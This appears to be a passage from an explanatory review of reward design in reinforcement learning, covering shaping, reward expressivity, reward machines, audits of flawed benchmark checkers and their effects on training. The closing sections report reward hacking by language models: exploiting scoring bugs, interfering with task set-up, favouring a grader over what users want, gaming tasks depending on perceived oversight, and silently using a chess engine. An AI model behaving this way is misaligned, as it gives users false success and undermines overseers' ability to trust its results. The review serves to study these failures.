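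GRPO in its usual form scores whole attempts. If all the attempts in a group start from the same state, potential-based shaping with this correction changes every total by the same amount, −Φ(*s*₀), so it has no effect on their advantages. For example, five failed pushes that leave a box at different distances from its mark still get the same score. Shaping of this kind can help only a training method that scores individual steps, such as one with a critic.

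A designer who wants the five pushes to score differently has to keep some reward for how close the box ends up to the mark, and that can change the goal. Suppose success is worth 1 and final closeness is worth up to another 1. A cautious push always stops just short of the mark and scores 0.9. A bolder push reaches the mark 40% of the time and scores 2, but otherwise loses the box and scores 0, so it averages 0.8. Training would therefore favour the cautious push, even though it never succeeds.

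### The same optimum, but different learning

The guarantee covers the best policy, but an agent may stop training long before it finds that policy. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora studied algorithms that estimate the future reward for each action in each state. He showed that potential-based shaping leads to exactly the same updates as using no shaping and raising each starting estimate by the potential of its state. The designer's potential is in effect a first guess, which experience gradually corrects.

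The ideal potential is the true value of each state, meaning the return that the best policy would get from there. With this potential, the right action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every wrong action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. However, a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task. Klassen describes a rough substitute from the 1999 experiments, in which an agent crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and each move went as intended 80% of the time. The estimate of a state's value was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

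In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested how wrong judgments of progress affect learning. They show pairs of images to a small vision-language model, ask it which is closer to the goal, and train a potential on the answers. In one experiment, they replaced the model with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained a simulated robot arm to open a door. When at least 60% of the answers were right, the arm learned faster. When most were wrong, the potential steered the arm away from the goal, and early results tended to be worse than with no shaping. The arm still learned the task eventually, even when every answer was wrong. These agents ended up ahead of the ones without shaping, perhaps because a misleading potential still made them explore more.

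Using the model's judgements as a direct reward was riskier, and interfered with learning a good policy on three of five simulated tasks. On one of the three, pressing a button, potential-based shaping led to a better policy than even a hand-written dense reward did, although the model behind the potential had labelled only 59% of test pairs correctly. Müller and Kudenko ran each method only five times per task, but the results fit the theory that errors in a potential slow learning, while errors in an ordinary reward can change what the agent learns to do.

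*Beyond Pixels* (2026) reports that applying potential-based shaping directly to robot manipulation can make training unstable, because successful and failed states are often close together. For example, a robot may drop an object when it is one step from finishing. Exploration can also get stuck in flat regions or at local peaks of the potential, especially in long tasks. The paper therefore adds a second potential that rises each time the robot reaches a milestone.

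The size of the potential matters too. Suppose success earns a reward of 1 and the state just before it has a potential of 3. With no discounting and a final potential of zero, the successful step scores 1 + 0 − 3 = −2. The full return is still higher for success, but an agent that has not yet learned to connect this loss with its earlier gains may learn to avoid finishing. Müller and Kudenko keep every potential below 0.9 so that reaching the goal always gives a positive reward.

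### What can a reward express at all?

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal in the original reward, which raises the question of whether every goal can be written as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this for *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but nothing earlier. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole attempts. Under each definition, they found tasks that no Markov reward captures.

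One example is the task of moving in a constant direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The agent may always go left or always go up, but it may not turn. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) briefly explains why a Markovian reward cannot specify this task. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal actions on every square. A policy that goes left on one square and up on the next is therefore also optimal, even though it turns.

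Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn and should ring a bell in exactly one of them. It earns *a* for ringing in the first room and *b* for staying silent there, and *c* for ringing in the second room and *d* for staying silent there. The two acceptable policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unacceptable ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

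Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no matching reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Their paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. The algorithm needs a complete description of a finite environment, so it is little help to someone writing a reward for a real robot. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

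### Giving the reward a memory

Both examples fail because the reward can't take account of what the agent did earlier. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply the missing memory with a small program that moves between a fixed set of states as events happen. In their main example, an agent in an office has to fetch coffee and then deliver it, without stepping on any of the decorations and breaking them:

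| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Reaches the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Either | Breaks a decoration | Finished | 0 |

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) traces a successful route on a similar grid. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down two squares to the office at (4, 4), where it earns 1. If it had gone straight down from the start, it would have entered the office with the same last move but earned 0. The reward therefore depends on the reward machine's state as well as the agent's position. If the agent can observe both, the reward is Markov again and ordinary training algorithms work.

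The bell task needs a reward machine that records whether the robot rang the bell in the first room, and the grid task needs one that records the first direction. A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep an unlimited count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square. It also needs a separate system to detect events. This is trivial on a grid, but a real robot would need a camera or other sensor to detect whether it was holding coffee.

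Because the rules are visible, the agent can also learn more from each attempt. If it reaches the office without coffee, it earns nothing, but the training program can work out what the same steps would have earned with coffee and use them to teach the agent the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a standard table-based algorithm still learns the best policy when it reuses experience this way. A different method, which trains a separate skill for each stage, can produce a worse policy because it learns to reach the nearest coffee machine as fast as possible, even if another one would make the whole trip shorter.

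The states of a reward machine can have potentials too. If "no coffee yet" has a potential of 0, "has coffee" 0.5 and "finished" 0, then without discounting, fetching the coffee earns 0.5 and delivering it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the total is still 1. A plain bonus of 0.5 for every visit to the coffee machine would encourage the agent to walk back and forth in front of it, much as the bicycle went round in circles. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically from how much reward can still follow each state of the reward machine.

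### Which goals fit a simple reward?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis. They state exactly what a goal must be like for it to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

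| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before A and B can weaken the preference between them but not reverse it |

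The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms of expected utility. These four guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. The fifth axiom makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone and allows the discount factor to vary from step to step. The theorem has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean.

The bell task breaks the fifth axiom because the agent's action in the first room reverses the designer's preference in the second. The designer prefers silence there if the agent rang in the first room, and ringing if it didn't. Bowling and colleagues trace an example from Abel and colleagues with the same structure to this axiom. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out such requirements from the start, because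 they count two policies as equally good if they produce the same histories.

The two papers are compatible. Bowling and colleagues describe which tasks a reward can express, and Abel and colleagues give examples of tasks it can't express when what counts as the state is fixed. If a task violates only the fifth axiom, extra memory can fix the problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If its designer cares enough about a predictable total, the agent should remember the first number and choose the other one, so that the total is always 1.

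Memory doesn't help with goals that break the other axioms. A common example is a goal with a hard limit on an average. Suppose a delivery robot should carry as many parcels as it can while using no more than 10 units of energy per trip on average. A fast route delivers 3 parcels for 12 units, a medium route 2 for 10, and a slow route 1 for 8. The medium route is better than the fast one, which exceeds the limit. But if the robot takes the slow route on half its trips, the fast route becomes the better choice for the other half, because the robot then averages 2 parcels for 10 units, compared with 1.5 parcels for 9 units with the medium route. Mixing the slow route equally with each of the other two reverses the preference between them, which the independence axiom forbids.

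Bowling and colleagues think the hypothesis doesn't cover such a goal. A designer might still try to replace the limit with a penalty for each unit of energy used. If the penalty per unit is worth less than half a parcel, the fast route scores highest and the robot goes over budget. If it is worth more, the slow route scores highest and the robot leaves energy unused. At exactly half a parcel, all three routes score the same, so no fixed penalty makes the robot deliver as much as it can within the limit.

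## How often do the rules misjudge success?

A checker can pass an attempt that failed (a *false positive*) or fail an attempt that succeeded (a *false negative*). To count these mistakes, someone has to judge the same attempts in another way, usually by reviewing a recording. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, first for web and desktop tasks and then for robot simulators.

### Web and desktop tasks

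For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models at web tasks from five benchmarks, including WebArena. Six experts split the attempts between them and judged from the screenshots, actions and reasoning whether each had achieved the user's goal. A second expert also labelled one set of attempts and agreed with the first 89.3% of the time, so some of the expert labels are wrong.

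The table compares the benchmarks' own rules and three model judges against these labels. *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, and *recall* is the share of real successes that passed.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The rules missed 44% of the real successes. They gave 0.67 passes for each real success (recall divided by precision), and GPT-4o gave 1.19, so the rules counted a third too few successes and GPT-4o about a fifth too many. None of the 12 model judges reached 70% precision.

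The rules underestimated some agents more than others. On WebArena, experts judged that the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%. The rules put them at 25.6% and 29.5%, ranking the Qwen2.5-VL agent higher.

Rules and model judges fail for different reasons. When the task is to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, the rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it fails the agent if an agent gives that answer in a full sentence. Model judges tend to accept the agent's own account of what it did. One agent had to buy a box of cereal but stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

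Those judges date from 2024 and early 2025. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 300 tasks from the same collection that the Claude and Qwen agents had both attempted. Claude led Qwen by 10.67 percentage points under the expert labels but by only 0.67 points under the benchmarks' own rewards. Under Astra, a newer judge, Claude led by 8.33 points when the question was whether the task had probably succeeded, and by 1.33 points when it was whether the record supported success. Both questions concerned the same attempts, so a large part of the lead depended on how the researchers worded the question.

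Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked only at attempts that a benchmark had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed all 150. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models had disagreed. Their combined verdict was that 15.3% of the failure marks were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%:

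| Benchmark | Failures audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Another 3.3% were unclear. The total also depends on who judges. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% by one model to 20.2% by one human group.

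The rules miss 44% of successes in one audit, while only 10.7% of their failure verdicts are wrong in the other, mostly because the first figure is a share of successful attempts and the second is a share of failure verdicts. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeed. With the precision and recall that Lù and colleagues measured, the rules would pass about 17 of the 30, along with 3 failed attempts. They would fail the other 80 attempts, including 13 that had succeeded, so 16% of the failure verdicts would be wrong. The two audits are also not independent, since 93 of the 150 attempts came from AgentRewardBench.

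WorkArena's clean result comes from checkers that inspect specific records and fields in ServiceNow, the business software platform where its tasks take place. They don't have to interpret sentences. In AgentRewardBench, too, every WorkArena attempt that the rules passed had succeeded. However, 24 attempts is a small sample. If 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about 8% of the time.

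### Robot simulators

A robot simulator tracks the exact position of every object, so success ought to be easier to check there. Developers usually test their checkers on expert demonstrations, which confirms only that a checker accepts one good way of doing the task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond such demonstrations for mistakes in the checkers for all 142 tasks of three simulated benchmarks.

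The SimAudit method has a language model read the instruction and the checker's code separately and list what each requires. Where the two differ, the model proposes up to four situations that the checker might misjudge. It then writes a program to produce each situation in the simulator, if possible through ordinary robot movements, and runs the original checker. In one task, the robot has to place a computer mouse on a stand. The checker tests whether the mouse is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the program has told the grippers to open, but it doesn't test height. SimAudit had the robot hold the mouse 21 cm above the stand and sent the command to open, and the checker reported success while the fingers were still closed.

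A vision-language model that had not seen the code then judged pictures of each scene. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 such models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at judging robot attempts, where guessing would give 0.5. Because these models are not very reliable, two people checked every defect that SimAudit reported and confirmed them all.

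Of 568 proposed situations, 183 produced the predicted verdict. After the review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects remained, in 49 of the 142 tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | Failures that pass | Successes that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 25 | 20 | 11 |
| RoboCasa365 | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| RoboDojo | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 49 | 40 | 21 |

About a third of the tasks have a known defect. The true share is probably higher, because the search stopped at four guesses per task. But this count covers flaws in the code, which matter only if robots encounter them.

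Song and colleagues repaired the checkers, confirmed that the repaired versions still accepted 1,233 expert demonstrations, and scored the same attempts by existing policies with both the original and repaired versions. On RoboTwin 2.0, where they ran all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed, depending on the policy. The largest change was 9.1%, for one policy on RoboDojo. The RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 figures cover only tasks with a known defect, so they overstate the error rate for each benchmark as a whole. The policies kept the same ranking on all three benchmarks.

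These averages hide large errors on single tasks. In "click bell", the simulator can report contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, so a gripper that stops just above the bell passes. With the repaired checker, the success rate of the X-VLA policy fell from 95% to 20%, and that of π₀.₅ fell to zero. A third policy's success rate did not change, because it was pressing the bell.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Faster and Better?*, did find rankings that changed. They had noticed that some methods for speeding up a robot's model also seemed to make it more successful, which is suspicious because these methods only approximate the original model's calculations. Their audit of seven benchmarks found 22 bugs and four design limitations, not all of them in checkers. Some bugs start the scene in an impossible state, and one limitation is unrealistic weights, such as a 1-gram hammer.

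In one task, the robot had to put a shoe on a mat, and the checker also required the toe to point a particular way. The original model scored 65% and a faster version 68%. Once the checker accepted both directions, the original scored 74% and the faster version 69%. The two audits are consistent because Chen and colleagues compared versions of one model on single tasks, where a few percentage points determine the ranking, while Song and colleagues averaged over many tasks and compared policies that were often much further apart.

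### Where do the errors come from?

Most of the errors in these audits fall into five kinds:

| Kind of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative solution rejected | A full sentence naming the right park fails an exact match | A success fails |
| Unstated requirement | The shoe has to point one way | A success fails |
| Loose threshold or missing condition | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | A failure passes |
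| Wrong quantity measured | The checker reads the command to open the gripper, not the fingers | Either |
| Changed environment | A website's new layout hides the element that the checker reads | A success fails |

Unstated requirements are especially hard on an agent that has only the instruction to go by. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a coding agent controls simulated robots by writing its own programs, without demonstrations or access to the checker. The paper sorts 413 failed attempts by cause. In 79 of them the agent missed a criterion that the instruction didn't state, and in 19 the checker contradicted the instruction. These 98 attempts make up 24% of the failures. In 14 attempts at opening a drawer, the agent pulled it out by 62 to 136 mm and stopped, but the checker required more than 140 mm. The developers classified their own system's failures, so they had some reason to blame the benchmark,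 but anyone can check the 140 mm threshold in the code.

The share also varied, from 13% of the failures on RoboCasa365 to 57% on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of the LIBERO tasks. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case in LIBERO-PRO, where the robot is told to turn on the stove but the checker requires the stove to be off. On one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, their fixes raised the original model's success rate from 0.4% to 53.2%.

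Sometimes the threshold for success isn't stated anywhere and has no natural value. In a scanning task, Chen and colleagues varied how far off-centre the object could be and still count as a success. At 25 mm, the original model scored 31% and a faster version scored 36%. At 50 mm, the original scored 58% and the faster version 50%. Neither limit is a bug, but the choice between them determines which model scores higher.

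A correct checker can also become wrong later. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because the live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered a leading open agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. The five broken AssistantBench tasks in the audit by Dong and colleagues also depended on the live web, where agents ran into dead search engines and tests meant to keep out bots.

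In Zhu and colleagues' best-known example, the success rule is missing a condition. τ-bench tests agents that handle customer requests, and 38% of its airline tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The checker counts these tasks as solved if the booking database stays the same. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did.

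Zhu and colleagues also found that WebArena's checkers overestimate success by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because some of them ignore irrelevant text around the right answer. In AgentRewardBench, the same benchmark's rules undercounted success. The results differ because Zhu and colleagues measured particular loopholes, while AgentRewardBench measured the net result of all errors. WebArena's rules make both kinds of mistake, but in AgentRewardBench's expert-labelled sample they wrongly rejected more attempts than they wrongly accepted.

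### What does a wrong verdict do in training?

Take the group of five box-pushing attempts that should score 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and suppose the checker misjudges one of them. GRPO then gives that attempt the wrong advantage:

| Scores | The misjudged attempt | Its advantage should be | Its advantage is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | A success marked as a failure | +1.22 | −0.50 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | A failure marked as a success | −0.82 | +0.82 |

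Either mistake pushes the policy in the wrong direction for that attempt. Their effects differ more when successes are rare. If a group has only one success and the checker misses it, all five scores are 0 and the policy doesn't change. If all five attempts fail and the checker passes one, that failure gets an advantage of +2.0.

What matters in the long run is whether such mistakes cancel out. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of language models, start with errors that strike at random. If the checker passes a share ρ⁺ of failures and rejects a share ρ⁻ of successes, the average reward for an attempt whose correct reward is *r*\* is

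$$\rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\, r^{*}$$

The first term is the same for every attempt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is the correct reward multiplied by *J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. As long as *J* is positive, the policy still learns in the right direction on average, only more slowly. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

In the earlier example with 30 real successes in 100 attempts, the AgentRewardBench rules have a *J* of about 0.51, and GPT-4o as a judge has about 0.68. By this measure GPT-4o would be the better reward, even though it passes more than three times as many failures as the rules do.

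In most experiments, random errors do limited damage. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write short Python programs and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing the results for up to 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of several points. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

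In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which also used programming tasks, false positives hurt performance slightly more than false negatives did at the same *J*. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3, the model solved 14.6% of problems when most errors were false positives and 16.0% when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8% with a perfect checker.

Unlike random errors, a bug in a checker misjudges the same behaviour every time, so the policy can learn that behaviour. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on simple arithmetic tasks with deliberately faulty checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't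 cause this damage, because it earned too little reward for the policy to adopt it.

False negatives of this regular kind are usually milder, because the policy can often learn to avoid them. For example, when a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Some of the training was wasted on meeting an irrelevant condition, but the model still had to get the answer right.

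A false positive is worse if the policy can produce it reliably, and experiments on language models support this fairly well. Not every regular false positive is harmful, though. In one study described by Gupta and Joshi, weak tests for Python programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. The policy apparently never found a way to write wrong programs that passed the tests.

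There is almost no direct evidence on how flawed checkers affect the training of robots and screen agents. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents, and 44 of the 46 studies that did train a model used one from the Qwen family. The audits give some reason to worry. The "click bell" checker repeatedly passes the same wrong movement, and two existing policies already make that movement without any training on this checker. Reinforcement learning would probably make it more common. By contrast, a robot trained with the 140 mm drawer rule would learn to pull further, and a task broken by a website's redesign scores every attempt 0, so an agent learns nothing from it.

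Nearly all the checkers in these audits were written to evaluate finished agents, but some of the code also serves as a reward. SimpleVLA-RL used the simulator's success checks as its reward on 12 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks. SimAudit found defects in half of that benchmark's 50 tasks, though it isn't clear how many of the 12 are among them. A checker may also make more errors as a reward than an audit measured, because training moves the policy towards whatever the checker accepts. Training one policy with an original checker and another with Song and colleagues' repaired version would test this directly. So far, Song and colleagues have used the repaired checkers only to re-score already trained policies.

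## What do agents do when the rule leaves out part of the goal?

A designer writes a reward with a few behaviours in mind and checks that the rule ranks them correctly. For the box-pushing robot, these might be a clean push, a push that stops short and a push in the wrong direction, and a rule about the box's final position handles all three. During training, the agent tries a huge number of behaviours that the designer never thought of. If one of them scores well without achieving the goal, the reward does not discourage it. If it also scores better than the intended behaviour, or is easier to find by chance, training makes it more likely. The US standards agency NIST describes this as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

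A bug in a checker can start the same process. In most of the cases below, the code works as its author intended, but the author left out part of the goal.

### A boat race and a Lego brick

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and earn points for hitting targets along the course. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on this score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

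Some invented numbers show how circling can win. Suppose the course is worth 1,000 points and takes 100 seconds, while a loop in the lagoon is worth 60 points and takes 5 seconds. In 100 seconds the agent can complete 20 loops for 1,200 points, so circling already beats racing. The gap grows if the time limit is 300 seconds and the attempt ends at the finishing line. An obvious repair is a large bonus for finishing, say 5,000 points:

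| Plan | Points without the bonus | Points with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Circle for 200 seconds, then race | 3,400 | 8,400 |
| Circle for all 300 seconds | 3,600 | 3,600 |

The bonus makes the agent finish, but only at the last moment, because without discounting, 200 seconds of circling add 2,400 points however large the bonus is. Rewarding each target only once would work better, because the lagoon would then be worth 60 points in total. This would require a record of which targets the boat had already hit, the kind of memory a reward machine provides.

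The game's makers could leave winning the race out of the score because human players usually want to win anyway, but the agent had only the score to learn from.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wrote a reward to train a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. In one version, the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face while the gripper wasn't touching the brick. That face is one brick's height above the table when the red brick sits on the blue one, but it is about as high when the red brick lies upside down on the table. Turning the brick over is much easier than stacking it, and the arm learned to do that instead. The rule needed another condition, such as that the red brick be upright or directly above the blue one.

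Human judges can miss conditions too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, which fooled the person watching.

### Better agents, worse results

A gap in the rule may do no harm until the agent is good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments with nine flawed rewards. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and measured them on the true ones as well. They also made the agents more or less capable by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the accuracy of the observations. These are five of the nine cases:

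| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did better agents do worse on the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Motorway traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic restrictions | The political cost is missing | Yes, suddenly |
| Blood glucose control | Health risk replaces the patient's total cost | Yes, gradually |
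| The Atari game Riverraid | Jerky movement costs too little | No |

In the first traffic case, the agent controlled some of the cars at a junction where a slip road joins a motorway. Agents with small networks learned to merge, but above a certain network size, the agent instead stopped a car on the slip road and held up everyone behind it so that the cars already on the motorway could drive fast.

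Making some cars wait can raise the average speed. If 100 cars merge and all drive at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If ten cars wait on the slip road and the other 90 drive at 30, the average rises to 27. A waiting car counts as 0 in the average however long it stands there, even though the people in it may never get to work. Commuting time, by contrast, keeps growing while a car waits.

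More capable agents did worse on the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was sudden. In the other four cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward, at least among the agents Pan and colleagues trained. A designer who tracks only the flawed reward is unlikely to foresee a sudden drop, because that reward keeps rising as the agent improves. A trial with a smaller network can also look safe. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but none of their detectors worked well everywhere.

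### When is an omission safe?

Skalse and colleagues' proof that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable rests on how a policy's expected return depends on its behaviour:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d_{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

Here *d*_π(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these numbers weighted by the rewards. If two reward functions give genuinely different weights, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other.

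The result also holds for any smaller set of policies that includes some policy and every slight variation on it, because those variations include a change on which the two functions disagree.

Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot shows how much depends on the set of policies. Leaving only the kitchen out of the proxy is harmless if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But suppose the robot can also clean a room some of the time:

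| Policy | Proxy reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always clean the kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The proxy now ranks the two policies in the wrong order. For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the non-random ones in a small environment, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has some meaningfully different proxy that can't be hacked, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. The proof doesn't show whether a particular proxy can be hacked.

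Designers can keep the agent away from behaviour that the rule misjudges. A speed limit on the robot would stop it from throwing the box, whatever the reward. *Correlated Proxies* uses a softer restriction, a penalty for spending time in states that a trusted starting policy rarely visits. In tests that included the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, this worked better than the usual penalty for choosing different actions from that policy. Restrictions like these also discourage good solutions that nobody has thought of. For example, the robot that learned to push a can instead of lifting it was doing something that none of its demonstrations showed.

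### Agents that can read the goal

The boat agent had no information showing that the race mattered. A language model gets its task in words, and it has usually been trained on enough text to interpret them as people intend. It might therefore fill the gaps in a rule by itself.

Often it doesn't. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up of the task. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that the models knew that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. Rogero reproduces METR's results for different instructions:

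| Instruction added to the task | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The percentages are all multiples of five, as they would be with 20 attempts per instruction. With so few attempts, the differences between rows could easily be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

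Training a model on a rule may teach it to put the rule ahead of what people want. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on OpenAI's o3. The researchers gave the model beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward, then tested it where the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models with access to tools and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of attempts, depending on the model. Rogero notes that models with more reinforcement learning tended to have higher rates, but the models also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

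### Is the rule to blame, or the agent?

A small chess experiment shows how hard this question can be to answer. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated an earlier test in which a model is told it is being evaluated on "your ability to play chess" against a strong program. A win scores 1 and anything else scores 0. GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

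Hoang then changed the wording to "your own ability" and linked it to a short definition requiring the decisions to come from the model's own thinking. The definition didn't refer to engines or forbid any tools. GPT-6 Astra used the engine in 0 of 5 games and lost all of them. In another version, Hoang simply replaced "ability" with "own reasoning", and the model used the engine in 1 of 10 games.

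As with the box-throwing robot, it helps to run the reward function on the unwanted behaviour. A win by the engine scores 1, so the rule is incomplete, and a designer who wants to measure the model's own play should remove the engine from the computer. This test was designed for agents that learn only from the reward, but GPT-6 Astra also had an instruction, and it is unclear whether it understood that instruction and ignored it.

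Hoang thinks the model may not have knowingly broken a rule. A model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and it may simply have failed to guess a rule that nobody stated. The results fit this view, because a definition that forbade nothing was enough to change the behaviour. They would also fit if the model suspected it wasn't supposed to use the engine and used it anyway until the wording was clearer. It is slightly suspicious that the model didn't mention the engine, but it might not have thought the engine worth mentioning if it saw nothing wrong with using it.

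A reader, Brendan Long, replied that the distinction does little to reassure users. Hoang could try 41 wordings and see which ones worked, while a user with a real task has to know beforehand that the agent will do what they mean.

The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* offers better evidence about motives. It reports that how much one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gamed tasks depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success would earn points. A simple misunderstanding of the instructions wouldn't depend on the model's beliefs about oversight. Cheating can be measured without first settling the motive. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal, without assuming any intent to deceive.

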